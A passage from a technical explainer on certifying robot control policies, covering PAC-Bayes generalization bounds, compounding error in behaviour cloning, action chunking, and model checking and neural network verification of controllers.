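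Training may involve testing thousands of policies in the same corridor, with the boxes in the same places, so it usually takes place in a simulator. If the runs contain random noise, such as sensor errors, Majumdar and colleagues treat the noise as an extra random component drawn alongside the policy. This doesn't loosen the bound, because training can't change how the noise is distributed.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

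The union bound applies the same penalty to every candidate policy, while a PAC-Bayes bound lets the engineers set the penalties in advance. Before they see the training environments, they choose a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies that favours the ones they expect to work. Training then produces a second distribution P, called the posterior, and the robot draws a policy from P at the start of each run. Despite the names, training doesn't have to use Bayes' rule. The bound holds even if the prior reflects a mistaken belief, although a poor prior makes it looser.

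> With confidence 1 − δ, for every P at once:  F(P) ≤ F̂(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

F(P) is the failure rate in new environments, averaged over policies drawn from P. F̂(P) is the same average over the N training environments. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved P from the prior P₀. For a list of policies, it is the sum of P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) over the list, and it is zero if P equals P₀.

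If P₀ spreads its probability evenly over a million policies and P puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, which is the same term that appears in the union bound for a million policies. If P instead keeps a tenth of P₀'s probability and discards the rest, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. A divergence of 30 corresponds to keeping about one part in ten trillion.

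The proof shows why the engineers must choose the prior first. It uses the divergence between two coins with probabilities p and q, kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For any policy fixed in advance, the average of exp(N · kl(F̂(π)‖F(π))) over random samples is at most 2√N. The same limit holds if we also average over policies drawn from P₀, because P₀ doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over P₀ therefore stays below 2√N/δ with confidence 1 − δ. To get from P₀ to P, we use the fact that the mean of any quantity under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the mean of its exponential under P₀. This gives

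> kl( F̂(P) ‖ F(P) ) ≤ ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / N

Since kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)², the square-root version follows. The kl version is tighter, especially for policies that rarely fail. Here are both for 1,000 environments and 99% confidence:

| Divergence from the prior | Margin, square-root version | Limit if no training run failed, kl version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 points | 0.87% |
| 30 | 13.9 points | 3.8% |
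| 1,000 | 71 points | 64% |

For a neural network, P₀ and P are usually normal distributions centered on two settings of the weights. If both have standard deviation σ, the divergence is half the sum of the squared changes in the weights, measured in units of σ. Moving each of 14,000 weights by one σ gives a divergence of 7,000, which makes the bound vacuous for 1,000 environments. Moving each by a tenth of σ gives a divergence of 70 and a margin of about 20 percentage points. A larger σ reduces the divergence for the same change in weights, but the robot then has to succeed with more noise in its weights. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experiments suggest that PAC-Bayes bounds are most valuable when the class of policies is large but the good ones lie close together.

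### Training against the bound

Since the right-hand side contains only known quantities, an algorithm can minimise it directly. For a short list of policies, Majumdar and colleagues run each one in each training environment and record the costs. The best probabilities for the list are then the solution of a series of convex optimisation problems, which a standard solver can find in seconds. For neural networks they use gradient descent:

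1. Choose a prior over the weights, and start the posterior from some central setting with some amount of noise.
2. Draw random noise, add it to the central weights, and run the resulting policy in the training environments.
3. Adjust the central weights and the amount of noise so as to lower the sum of the cost and the margin.
4. When training ends, freeze the posterior, draw many policies from it, and measure their average failure rate in the training environments.
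5. Add a small allowance for the finite number of policies drawn, and compute the final limit from the kl version.

A collision either happens or doesn't, so small changes in the weights usually leave the cost unchanged and give the algorithm no gradient to follow. Training therefore uses a smoother cost, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle, but the final bound is calculated from actual failures.

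Majumdar and colleagues tried this on a wheeled robot, a grasping arm and a small drone. All the guarantees hold with 99% confidence:

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance, 50 candidate policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Obstacle avoidance, 50 candidate policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
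| Obstacle avoidance, 10 adjustable weights | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone flight, 100 candidate policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

The simulated wheeled robot drove for five seconds at 2.5 m/s through a walled area containing 20 to 40 cylinders. Its policies were simple formulas that steer away from nearby obstacles. Each formula had two adjustable numbers, and the team chose 50 combinations of them in advance. The divergence from a uniform prior over 50 policies can't exceed ln 50, or about 3.9, which is why the guarantee comes so close to the rate measured in 100,000 new environments. When the team allowed ten freely adjustable weights, the robot did slightly better because the larger class contains better policies, but the guarantee from 100 environments fell from 82.2% to 77.6% because the bound includes a larger penalty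 for searching that class.

In the grasping task, a simulated arm had to lift unfamiliar objects. A network already trained on photographs processed the depth images, and training adjusted only the three layers after it. The gap of more than eleven percentage points between the guaranteed and measured rates comes from the divergence and from the use of only 1,000 policies to estimate the training failure rate. At a failure rate near 18%, the allowance for error in that estimate is about five points. The team suggests that drawing more policies would improve the bound.

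The policy flew a real drone, but its training environments were simulated, so the 88.6% guarantee applies only to simulated flights. The drone carried no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The 18 successes in 20 flights are consistent with the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to test it well. The exact binomial bound only places the success rate on hardware above about 72% at 95% confidence.

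### Difficulties with random policies and priors

Majumdar and colleagues list two main problems with their method. The first is that the guarantee covers a random choice of policy, whereas users of safety-critical robots may prefer a single fixed one. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) makes the same point about PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks in general. If the average failure rate is at most 12.1%, a policy drawn once and then kept could fail considerably more often. The average guarantees only that fewer than half of the draws have a failure rate above 24.2%. An engineer who wants to keep one draw can test it in new environments and apply the bounds for a finished policy. Majumdar and colleagues also suggest looking for bounds designed for deterministic policies, such as those based on how little a trained policy changes when one training environment is changed.

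The second problem is choosing the prior. They used simple priors, giving the listed policies equal probabilities and, for grasping, favouring the object's centre of mass. They suggest building priors from physical models, existing controllers or human demonstrations, and several later papers do something like this.

Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, divided the environments into two parts. They trained a prior on the first part and computed the bound on the second. The bound is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the second part. Their simulated drone uses a depth image to pick one of 25 short manoeuvres. With 4,000 environments for the bound, they guaranteed a score of at least 78.45%. The score is the share of the twelve-second flight that the drone completes before hitting anything, not the share of flights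 without a collision, so a drone that crashed four fifths of the way through every flight would satisfy the guarantee.

*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2021) derives the prior from human demonstrations. A network first compresses the experts' various ways of doing a task into a small set of numbers. Training against the bound then adjusts only the distribution of those numbers. For grasping mugs, this gave a guaranteed success rate of 93%.

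Agarwal and colleagues raised the figure to 94.6% with the same 500 mugs. They used a program to generate hollow cylinders as crude imitations of mugs, trained policies on 50 different sets of cylinders, and used the 500 mugs only to decide how much probability to give each policy. The bound holds even though the cylinders have no handles. On hardware, the arm lifted a mug in 29 of 30 attempts. The attempts used the same ten mugs three times each, so they are not 30 independent draws from the distribution of mugs.

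Other versions of the PAC-Bayes bound cover environments from a somewhat different distribution, or the worst disturbances within each run.

### The case for a held-out test set

Engineers could instead set some environments aside, train on the rest, and apply the exact binomial bound to the finished policy. This works for a single deterministic network of any size and needs no prior or divergence.

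It would also have given a tighter guarantee in the grasping experiment. To check their result, Majumdar and colleagues tried the policy on 1,000 new objects, and it failed on 180. By the exact binomial bound, those trials alone support a success rate of at least 79% with 99% confidence, compared with 70.6% from PAC-Bayes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the higher figure required 1,000 objects beyond the original 2,000. But if the team had trained on half of the original objects and tested on the other half, the guarantee would still have been higher unless the smaller training set had made the policy much worse.

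For the 50 obstacle-avoidance policies, the two methods give about the same guarantee. The binomial bound would guarantee a success rate of about 87.8% with 500 of the 1,000 environments held out and a failure rate of 8.8%. PAC-Bayes guaranteed 87.9% using all 1,000.

The usual argument for bounds that need no test set is that holding out test data leaves less for training. Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek (2023) make this argument in *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* and add that it matters most when data are scarce. Data are often scarce in robotics, where someone may have to scan each building or measure each object's mass and friction. But a policy trained on a large simulated dataset may lose little if its designers reserve a few hundred real environments for testing.

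A better argument for PAC-Bayes is that it allows engineers to reuse the same environments. Engineers who dislike a test result usually change the policy and test again on those environments. After a hundred such attempts, they need at least the union bound, which raises Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 environments from 4.8 to 6.8 percentage points at 99% confidence, and they must have set the number of attempts in advance. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so engineers can compute it after each training step and stop when it is lowest.

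The margin may also improve the policy by discouraging overfitting to the training environments. In the grasping experiment, the PAC-Bayes policy succeeded on 82.0% of the new objects, while a network of the same design trained without the margin succeeded on 78.0%. This is only one comparison, and engineers could get any such benefit without relying on the certificate by training with the margin and then using a held-out set for the guarantee.

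In practice, PAC-Bayes and held-out testing have become more similar. In the mug experiment, the policies came from training on synthetic cylinders, and the real mugs served almost as a test set for choosing among 50 candidates. A union bound over 50 policies would add a ln 50 term, the same amount PAC-Bayes adds for selecting one of them. PAC-Bayes has a clearer advantage when training on the real environments must do more than choose from a short list and the prior is good enough to keep the divergence small. For a large network without such a prior, a held-out test set is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound.

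### Deep reinforcement learning and large models

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes bounded losses and i.i.d. data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) write in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* that earlier bounds for reinforcement learning also grew quickly with the number of future steps that matter to the reward, which made them vacuous for the long tasks now common.

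Zitouni and colleagues' own bound, published in 2026, accounts for the dependence between steps through the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the distribution of the robot's state hardly depends on where it started. They report non-vacuous certificates on several simulated control tasks for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that learns from stored experience. The training data come from older versions of the policy, so the bound reweights each recorded run by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the older one. Large weights would make the estimate unstable, so they cap the weights. Capping can only understate the expected reward, so the certificate stays valid.

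The certificate concerns the average reward in the decision process that supplied the data. Majumdar and colleagues bound the cost in environments the robot has never seen, which is closer to showing whether it will be safe in a new building. An average reward may also hide failures, because very good performance on most runs can offset occasional crashes.

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, run an already trained policy for a modest number of evaluation episodes and train separate networks to predict the rewards it collects. They split the evaluation data into portions, use each portion to build a prior for the next, and bound only the remaining error at each stage. On simulated walking tasks, they judge the certificates tight enough for practical use, and the certificates became tighter when they used more stages or the policy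 was more skilled. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to the networks that predict the rewards, so it certifies how predictable the policy's performance is. It doesn't limit the probability of a fall unless the engineers connect the reward to falls. The method also needs fresh evaluation runs, as a held-out test does.

For large models, the most promising idea is to measure complexity from a pretrained starting point. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* reports that researchers have obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for relatively small image classifiers with large datasets, and even for language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such bounds to language models trained on problems with checkable answers. It compresses the change that training makes to the weights and measures complexity by the length of the compressed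 description, so the billions of weights in the original model add nothing to it.

None of these results certifies a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The same approach could in principle cover such models, but the number of training environments needed would be the main obstacle. Suppose engineers could compress the change into one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. The divergence would be at least 8,000 × ln 2, or about 5,500. With 100,000 training environments and no failures, the limit on the failure rate would be about 5%. With 1,000 environments and no failures, it would be above 99%.

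*PAC-DP* (2026) comes closer to current practice in robot manipulation by applying PAC-Bayes training to diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. On standard manipulation tasks and a real Franka arm, the method succeeded more often than ordinary diffusion policies, particularly with few demonstrations. However, its bound limits the error in removing noise from the demonstrated actions. As the Frozen Lake example showed, a policy with a small average error of this kind can still fail often.

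## From errors per action to failures per run

Many robot policies, including most diffusion policies, learn by behaviour cloning. An expert, often a person with a remote control, performs the task many times, and the policy learns to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. This is supervised learning, so engineers can bound the average error per action, but the bound covers only the states that the expert visits. Once the policy controls the robot, a slightly wrong steering command can take it to a part of the corridor that no demonstration reached. The policy may make larger errors there, which take the robot even further away. Roboticists call this compounding error. It can happen even if nothing in the building has changed, because the policy's own actions shift the distribution of states the robot visits.

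The effect can be severe. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), policies that clone one action at a time succeeded in an average of 0.5% of runs across 51 manipulation tasks. The best of five improved variants reached 9.8%.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose that the robot chooses among discrete actions, such as left, right and straight on. Let ε be the error per action, meaning the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at a randomly chosen step of an expert run. Each of the T steps costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. Now compare the policy π with the expert π* in the same environment:

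1. Until the policy makes its first mistake, its run is identical to the expert's.
2. By the union bound, the probability of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the robot may stay in unfamiliar states until the end. At worst, the run then costs T more than the expert's.

> J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε · T = J(π*) + T²ε

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) add in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that it is tight, because in some problems the cost does grow this fast. In one example, a program predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before, and a wrong symbol makes all later ones wrong until another mistake corrects them. With an error rate of 0.001 per symbol, the program gets about 284 of 1,000 symbols wrong, compared with one if it always saw the correct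 previous symbol.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a sharper sum for a policy with the same error at every step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and at worst the robot loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. For ε = 0.001, which means that the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, this gives:

| Steps per run | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected steps lost, at worst | T²ε |
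|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6.8% | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 18% | 19 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps, T²ε equals the highest cost that any run can have, so the bound is vacuous.

For safety, the more useful cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for any other run. A mistake can then add at most 1, which removes one factor of T:

> F(π) ≤ F(π*) + Tε

This bound is still vacuous for 1,000 steps. It guarantees a failure rate within one percentage point of the expert's only if the policy disagrees with the expert at most once in 100,000 actions.

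### Labels on the learner's own states

More demonstrations don't necessarily reduce failures. Ross and Bagnell's team trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. Extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so the policy had no examples of how to get free.

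Their algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects these missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

With one lap per iteration, the kart stopped falling off after 15 iterations.

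The corresponding bound measures ε on the policy's own states. It also uses a number u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

> J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

We can prove this by letting the policy control the first t steps of a run and the expert control the rest. Moving the handover one step later affects the cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step, and the disagreement adds at most u. After T such moves, the policy controls the whole run.

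If the expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of five steps, u is 5. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound falls from 1,000 to 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T. When only collisions count, u is the largest amount by which one wrong action can raise the expert's own probability of a collision. This amount may be close to zero in the middle of a wide corridor but could be 1 at the top of a staircase, in which case uTε is no better than Tε.

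The theorem is of limited practical use as a safety certificate. Ross and colleagues show that at least one of the trained policies does almost as well as the best policy in hindsight on all the collected states, but that best policy may still make many errors. With a limited number of runs per iteration, their proof also needs on the order of u²T² ln(1/δ) iterations, which is more than 100 million for u = 5 and T = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. They expect a finer analysis would need far fewer, and the kart needed only 15. Because DAgger lets the robot make its mistakes during training, engineers who use it can usually also test the finished policy on whole runs, which bounds F without requiring u.

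### Whole demonstrations as data points

An average error of 0.001 per action can mean very different things. If the policy is wrong at every step of one run in a thousand, the other 999 runs are perfect. If it makes one mistake in each run of 1,000 steps, no run is perfect. Let q be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert run. In the first case q is 0.1%, and in the second it is 100%. Since a run without a disagreement is identical to the expert's, we have

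> F(π) ≤ F(π*) + q

The number of steps matters only if we estimate q from ε. We can avoid this by treating each demonstration as a single data point, just as the run-level bounds treat each run. By the zero-failure rule, if a finished policy matches every action in 460 new demonstrations, q is below 1% at 99% confidence, however long the demonstrations are. This test doesn't require running the robot under the policy's control.

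Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a standard form of training takes advantage of this. The algorithm minimises the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, summed over all steps. If R is the largest possible total reward of a run, n the number of demonstrations and M the number of candidate policies, then with confidence 1 − δ the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

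> 8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

If a successful run earns 1 and a failed one 0, R is 1. With a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, the learned policy's failure rate is at most 15 percentage points above the expert's after 1,000 demonstrations, and at most 1.5 points above it after 10,000. T doesn't appear in the formula. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss in normalised reward did not grow with the length of the task.

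The result assumes that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, that the same network controls every step, and that the expert is deterministic. With a separate network for each step, ln M grows in proportion to T. Human demonstrators are rarely deterministic, and for a random expert Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound that generally shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. They also show that under their assumptions no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on log-loss cloning for every class of policies. DAgger can still help when the candidates don't include the expert's policy, which is probably the usual situation in robotics.

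### Continuous actions

A real steering command is a number, so a policy that turns the wheel by 12.01 degrees when the expert turns it by 12 counts as disagreeing with the expert. The policy may disagree in this way at every step, so q can be 1 even if the errors are tiny. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) formalize this with a simple learning problem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Given n exact examples of a function with limited slope, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but the probability that it predicts a new value exactly is zero.

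We therefore have to measure how far the policy's commands are from the expert's and determine how that difference affects the robot's later states. The effect depends on the system's stability. Here, we call a system exponentially stable if changing one command by an amount e changes the state k steps later by at most C · ρᵏ · e, for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. The effect of each error then dies out, so we would expect small errors to remain harmless.

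Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physics are stable both without control and under the expert's control. Their result covers learners that don't know the physics and return a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and adds no more than a fixed amount of noise. For any such learner, in at least one of the problems they constructed, the error in operation over T steps is of order 1.05ᵀ times the achievable supervised error, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 30 for 70 steps and 17,000 for 200.

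The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look the same. The experts never deviate in a certain direction, say sideways, so the demonstrations don't show how they would react if they did. Let a be the strength of the learner's own reaction to a sideways deviation. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in one system and by −0.875 + a in the other. Deviations shrink only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, and even with the best compromise the deviation grows by 19% per step. Both systems would be stable if the robot did nothing, but a learner that copies the experts' visible actions cancels the effect that kept the first system stable.

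In experiments on such a system, ordinary cloned policies made larger errors in operation as training went on, while their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies. If the physics are unstable without control, the error can double at every step in the worst case, and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can prevent this.

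These theorems show that such systems exist, but not that they are common. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, yet its performance did not get worse as the task got longer. But an engineer who knows only that the supervised error is low cannot tell which kind of system a given robot is.

Rounding each command to the nearest of, say, 256 values makes the actions discrete again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that log-loss cloning then works with an optimal number of demonstrations, but that more demonstrations don't remove the rounding error. Their guarantee that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with T still assumes that the system is stable under the expert's control, and also that the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state.

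### Action chunking and noise injection

Many current policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot executes several of these actions before the policy observes the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that executing chunks prevents exponential growth in error if the physics are stable without feedback. During a chunk, the physics shrink a deviation, and the policy can't react to it and make it worse. With ρ = 0.9 and C = 1, a deviation falls to a tenth of its size in 22 steps. If it shrinks enough before the policy reacts again, the whole closed loop is stable, and the error in operation is at most a constant times the supervised error for any T. The robot has to execute the long chunks, because predicting them and using only the first action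 doesn't give this protection.

Zhang and colleagues call chunking "not a silver bullet" because of the stability condition. They argue that robot arms typically meet it when the policy commands positions for the gripper and a fast low-level controller tracks them. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the condition in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error to one action and replaying the rest of the chunk. At most states, the change in the error was too small or too uncertain to classify. At the remaining states, the error grew more often than it shrank. In demonstrations of picking and placing a can, the median rate was equivalent to the error growing by about 24% over 24 steps. Letting the policy replan after every step rarely made a growing error shrink.

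Goyal is a single independent researcher, and the measured rates depend strongly on the number of steps used to fit them. Still, the results suggest that engineers should measure stability before they rely on the theorem. Chunking may well improve performance for other reasons where the stability condition fails, so a high success rate with chunks is not evidence that the physics are stable. For example, people's actions depend on what they did earlier, and chunks can capture this dependence, although *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that it explains only part of the benefit.

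For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues recommend noise injection. In some demonstrations, a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands but records the commands without the noise, so the policy learns how the expert corrects each disturbance. The disturbances push the robot furthest in the directions where the closed loop amplifies errors most, which are also the directions where the policy most needs examples. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't require the expert to label the states the learner visits, and in simulated running tasks it performed about as well as such interactive methods. The proof assumes that the physics and the expert's policy are smooth, and that the expert's closed loop is stable.

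### What one must know about the closed loop

A bound on supervised error can support a safety claim if the learned policy's own closed loop is stable. Suppose that in each state of an expert run, the policy's command differs from the expert's by at most e. We can then regard the expert's run as a run of the learned policy with a disturbance of at most e at each step. If the loop is stable with constants C and ρ, the effects of these disturbances add up to at most

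> C · e · (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = C · e / (1 − ρ)

The robot therefore stays within this distance of the expert's path. For a command error equivalent to 1 mm of sideways movement, with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 1 cm. If each step instead multiplied deviations by 1.05, a single 1 mm error would grow to 3 cm in 70 steps and 17 m in 200.

Combining this with the zero-failure rule bounds the failures per run. If the command error stays below 1 mm throughout 460 new demonstrations, then with 99% confidence the robot stays within 1 cm of the expert's path in at least 99% of runs. Those runs are all safe if the expert keeps at least 1 cm of extra clearance. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result for average costs.

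C and ρ are hard to establish. Knowing that the expert is stable isn't enough, as the two-system example shows, and the demonstrations alone don't reveal how the learned policy behaves near the expert's path but not on it. Establishing C and ρ requires knowing the physics or measuring how the robot responds to disturbances under the learned policy. For example, *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses the low-level controllers that pull a robot's joints towards the commanded positions. Its bound on the probability of failure depends on the policy's validation loss multiplied by a factor for how strongly the controller amplifies errors. An engineer who compares controller settings by validation loss alone may therefore choose the wrong one.

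DAgger's bound relies on recoverability, which is a weaker condition in one respect, because it concerns what the expert could do after a mistake, not whether the learned policy is stable. But the engineer must measure the error per action on the states the learned policy visits, which requires running the policy.

A bound from whole runs needs neither condition, because each sampled run already includes the effects of the policy's mistakes, whether those effects die out or grow. The supervised approach is worth its extra assumptions mainly when test runs are dangerous or expensive and the engineers have good evidence that the learned closed loop is stable.

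## What formal verification proves about a learned controller

The bounds so far come from sampled runs or demonstrations, and all of them allow some failures. A proof that the corridor robot never hits a wall has to cover every allowed start. There are infinitely many, because the robot's position can be any real number in the 20 cm starting range, so a computer can't check them one by one. The simplest way around this is to use a model with a finite number of states.

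### Model checking on a finite model

Suppose we describe the corridor robot by 20 sideways positions, 36 headings and 5 speeds, which gives 3,600 states. In each state the policy chooses an action, and the robot may also receive a push to the left, a push to the right or no push. A model checker then works as follows:

1. Put all the starting states on a list.
2. For each state on the list, run the policy once and add every state that could come next.
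3. If an unsafe state joins the list, stop and report the path that led to it.
4. If no new states appear, stop. The policy is safe in this model.

With three possible pushes at each step, a run of seventy steps can unfold in about 2.5 × 10³³ ways from each starting state. The checker covers all of these runs with at most 3,600 evaluations of the policy, because it never needs to explore a state twice. The result also holds for runs of any length. The size of the network hardly affects the check, since the checker uses only the network's output in each state.

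If the pushes have known probabilities, a probabilistic model checker can compute the exact chance of a collision. Let p(x, k) be the probability that the robot enters the unsafe set within k steps from state x. It is 1 if x is unsafe, and p(x, 0) is 0 for every other state. For those other states, the checker then works upwards from k = 0:

> p(x, k+1) = Σ over x′ of Pr(x′ follows x under π) · p(x′, k)

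Suppose a model of the robot has only three states: middle, edge and wall. From the middle, the robot drifts to the edge with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. From the edge, it hits the wall with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the middle. The chance of a collision within two steps is 1% from the middle and 10% from the edge. Within seventy steps, it is 47% from the middle and 52% from the edge. This calculation gives a collision probability for every starting state, whereas test runs would give one failure rate averaged over the starting states.

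"Every state" here means every state of the finite model that the robot can reach. In principle the checker can always reach an answer, so it fails only when it runs out of memory or time. This happens easily, because each box that can stand in ten places multiplies the number of states by ten. Three such boxes turn the 3,600 states into 3.6 million.

A real robot can be anywhere within a cell of such a model. To cover every position, engineers must include a transition from one cell to another if any point in the first could lead to the second. The checker may then find a path to the wall that no actual run could follow, because the path enters a cell at one corner and leaves from another. Smaller cells can remove such false alarms, but they increase the number of states.

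Manganaris and colleagues find that methods based on discrete models can handle the richest specifications, such as requiring a robot to keep returning to two offices forever and stay out of a conference room whenever it is occupied. But they consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model faithfully represents the robot's surroundings, and they report that researchers now pay more attention to methods that scale better.

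### Proving properties of the network alone

Network verification handles continuous inputs directly but does not model the robot's physics. A typical property is "if there is a box less than a metre ahead on the right, steer left by at least 5 degrees", which covers a range of inputs.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a tiny example, where x is the distance to the box in metres and u is the steering angle to the left in degrees:

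> h₁ = ReLU(10x + 10),  h₂ = ReLU(20x − 10),  u = h₁ − h₂

We want to prove that u ≥ 5 for every x from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation passes the whole range through the network. This gives bounds of 10 to 20 for h₁ and 0 to 10 for h₂, so u lies between 10 − 10 = 0 and 20 − 0 = 20. The lower bound of 0 is too low to prove the property, even though the true range of u is only 10 to 15. It is too low because the calculation combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 0, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 1, and no single x produces both.

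One remedy is to split the range. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₂ is zero and u is between 10 and 15. For x between 0.5 and 1, interval arithmetic gives bounds of 5 and 20 for u. Since u is at least 5 in both halves, the property holds.

Another remedy is to use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Between x = 0 and x = 1, h₂ is at most 10x, so u is at least (10x + 10) − 10x = 10. This proves the property without splitting, because the lines preserve the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x.

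A constraint solver instead treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. In the example, u is 10x + 10 if x is at most 0.5 and 20 − 10x otherwise. The solver looks for an x with u < 5 in each case and finds none. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

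The leading tools combine these ideas in a method called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds on a graphics processor, split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and search for counterexamples at the same time. A proof covers every real-valued input in the stated range, including inputs the robot will never receive. "Unknown" means the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample before the time limit, so the property may still be true.

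Researchers compare these tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. The field had grown since the previous year, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on five benchmarks show what makes a problem hard:

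| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

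ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify ten properties of these networks, individual proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGG-16 but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the transformer benchmark excludes problems that a simpler method could easily prove. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input range, and some VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs checking, because no other tool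 came close and the benchmark has few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

### Reachable sets of the closed loop

Proving that the robot itself is safe also requires a model of its physics. The usual method starts with a set I of starting states. At each step, the computer bounds the actions the network could take, then bounds the states the robot could reach under any allowed disturbance. The resulting set is the starting set for the next step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, the modeled robot is safe from every start in I for the number of steps computed.

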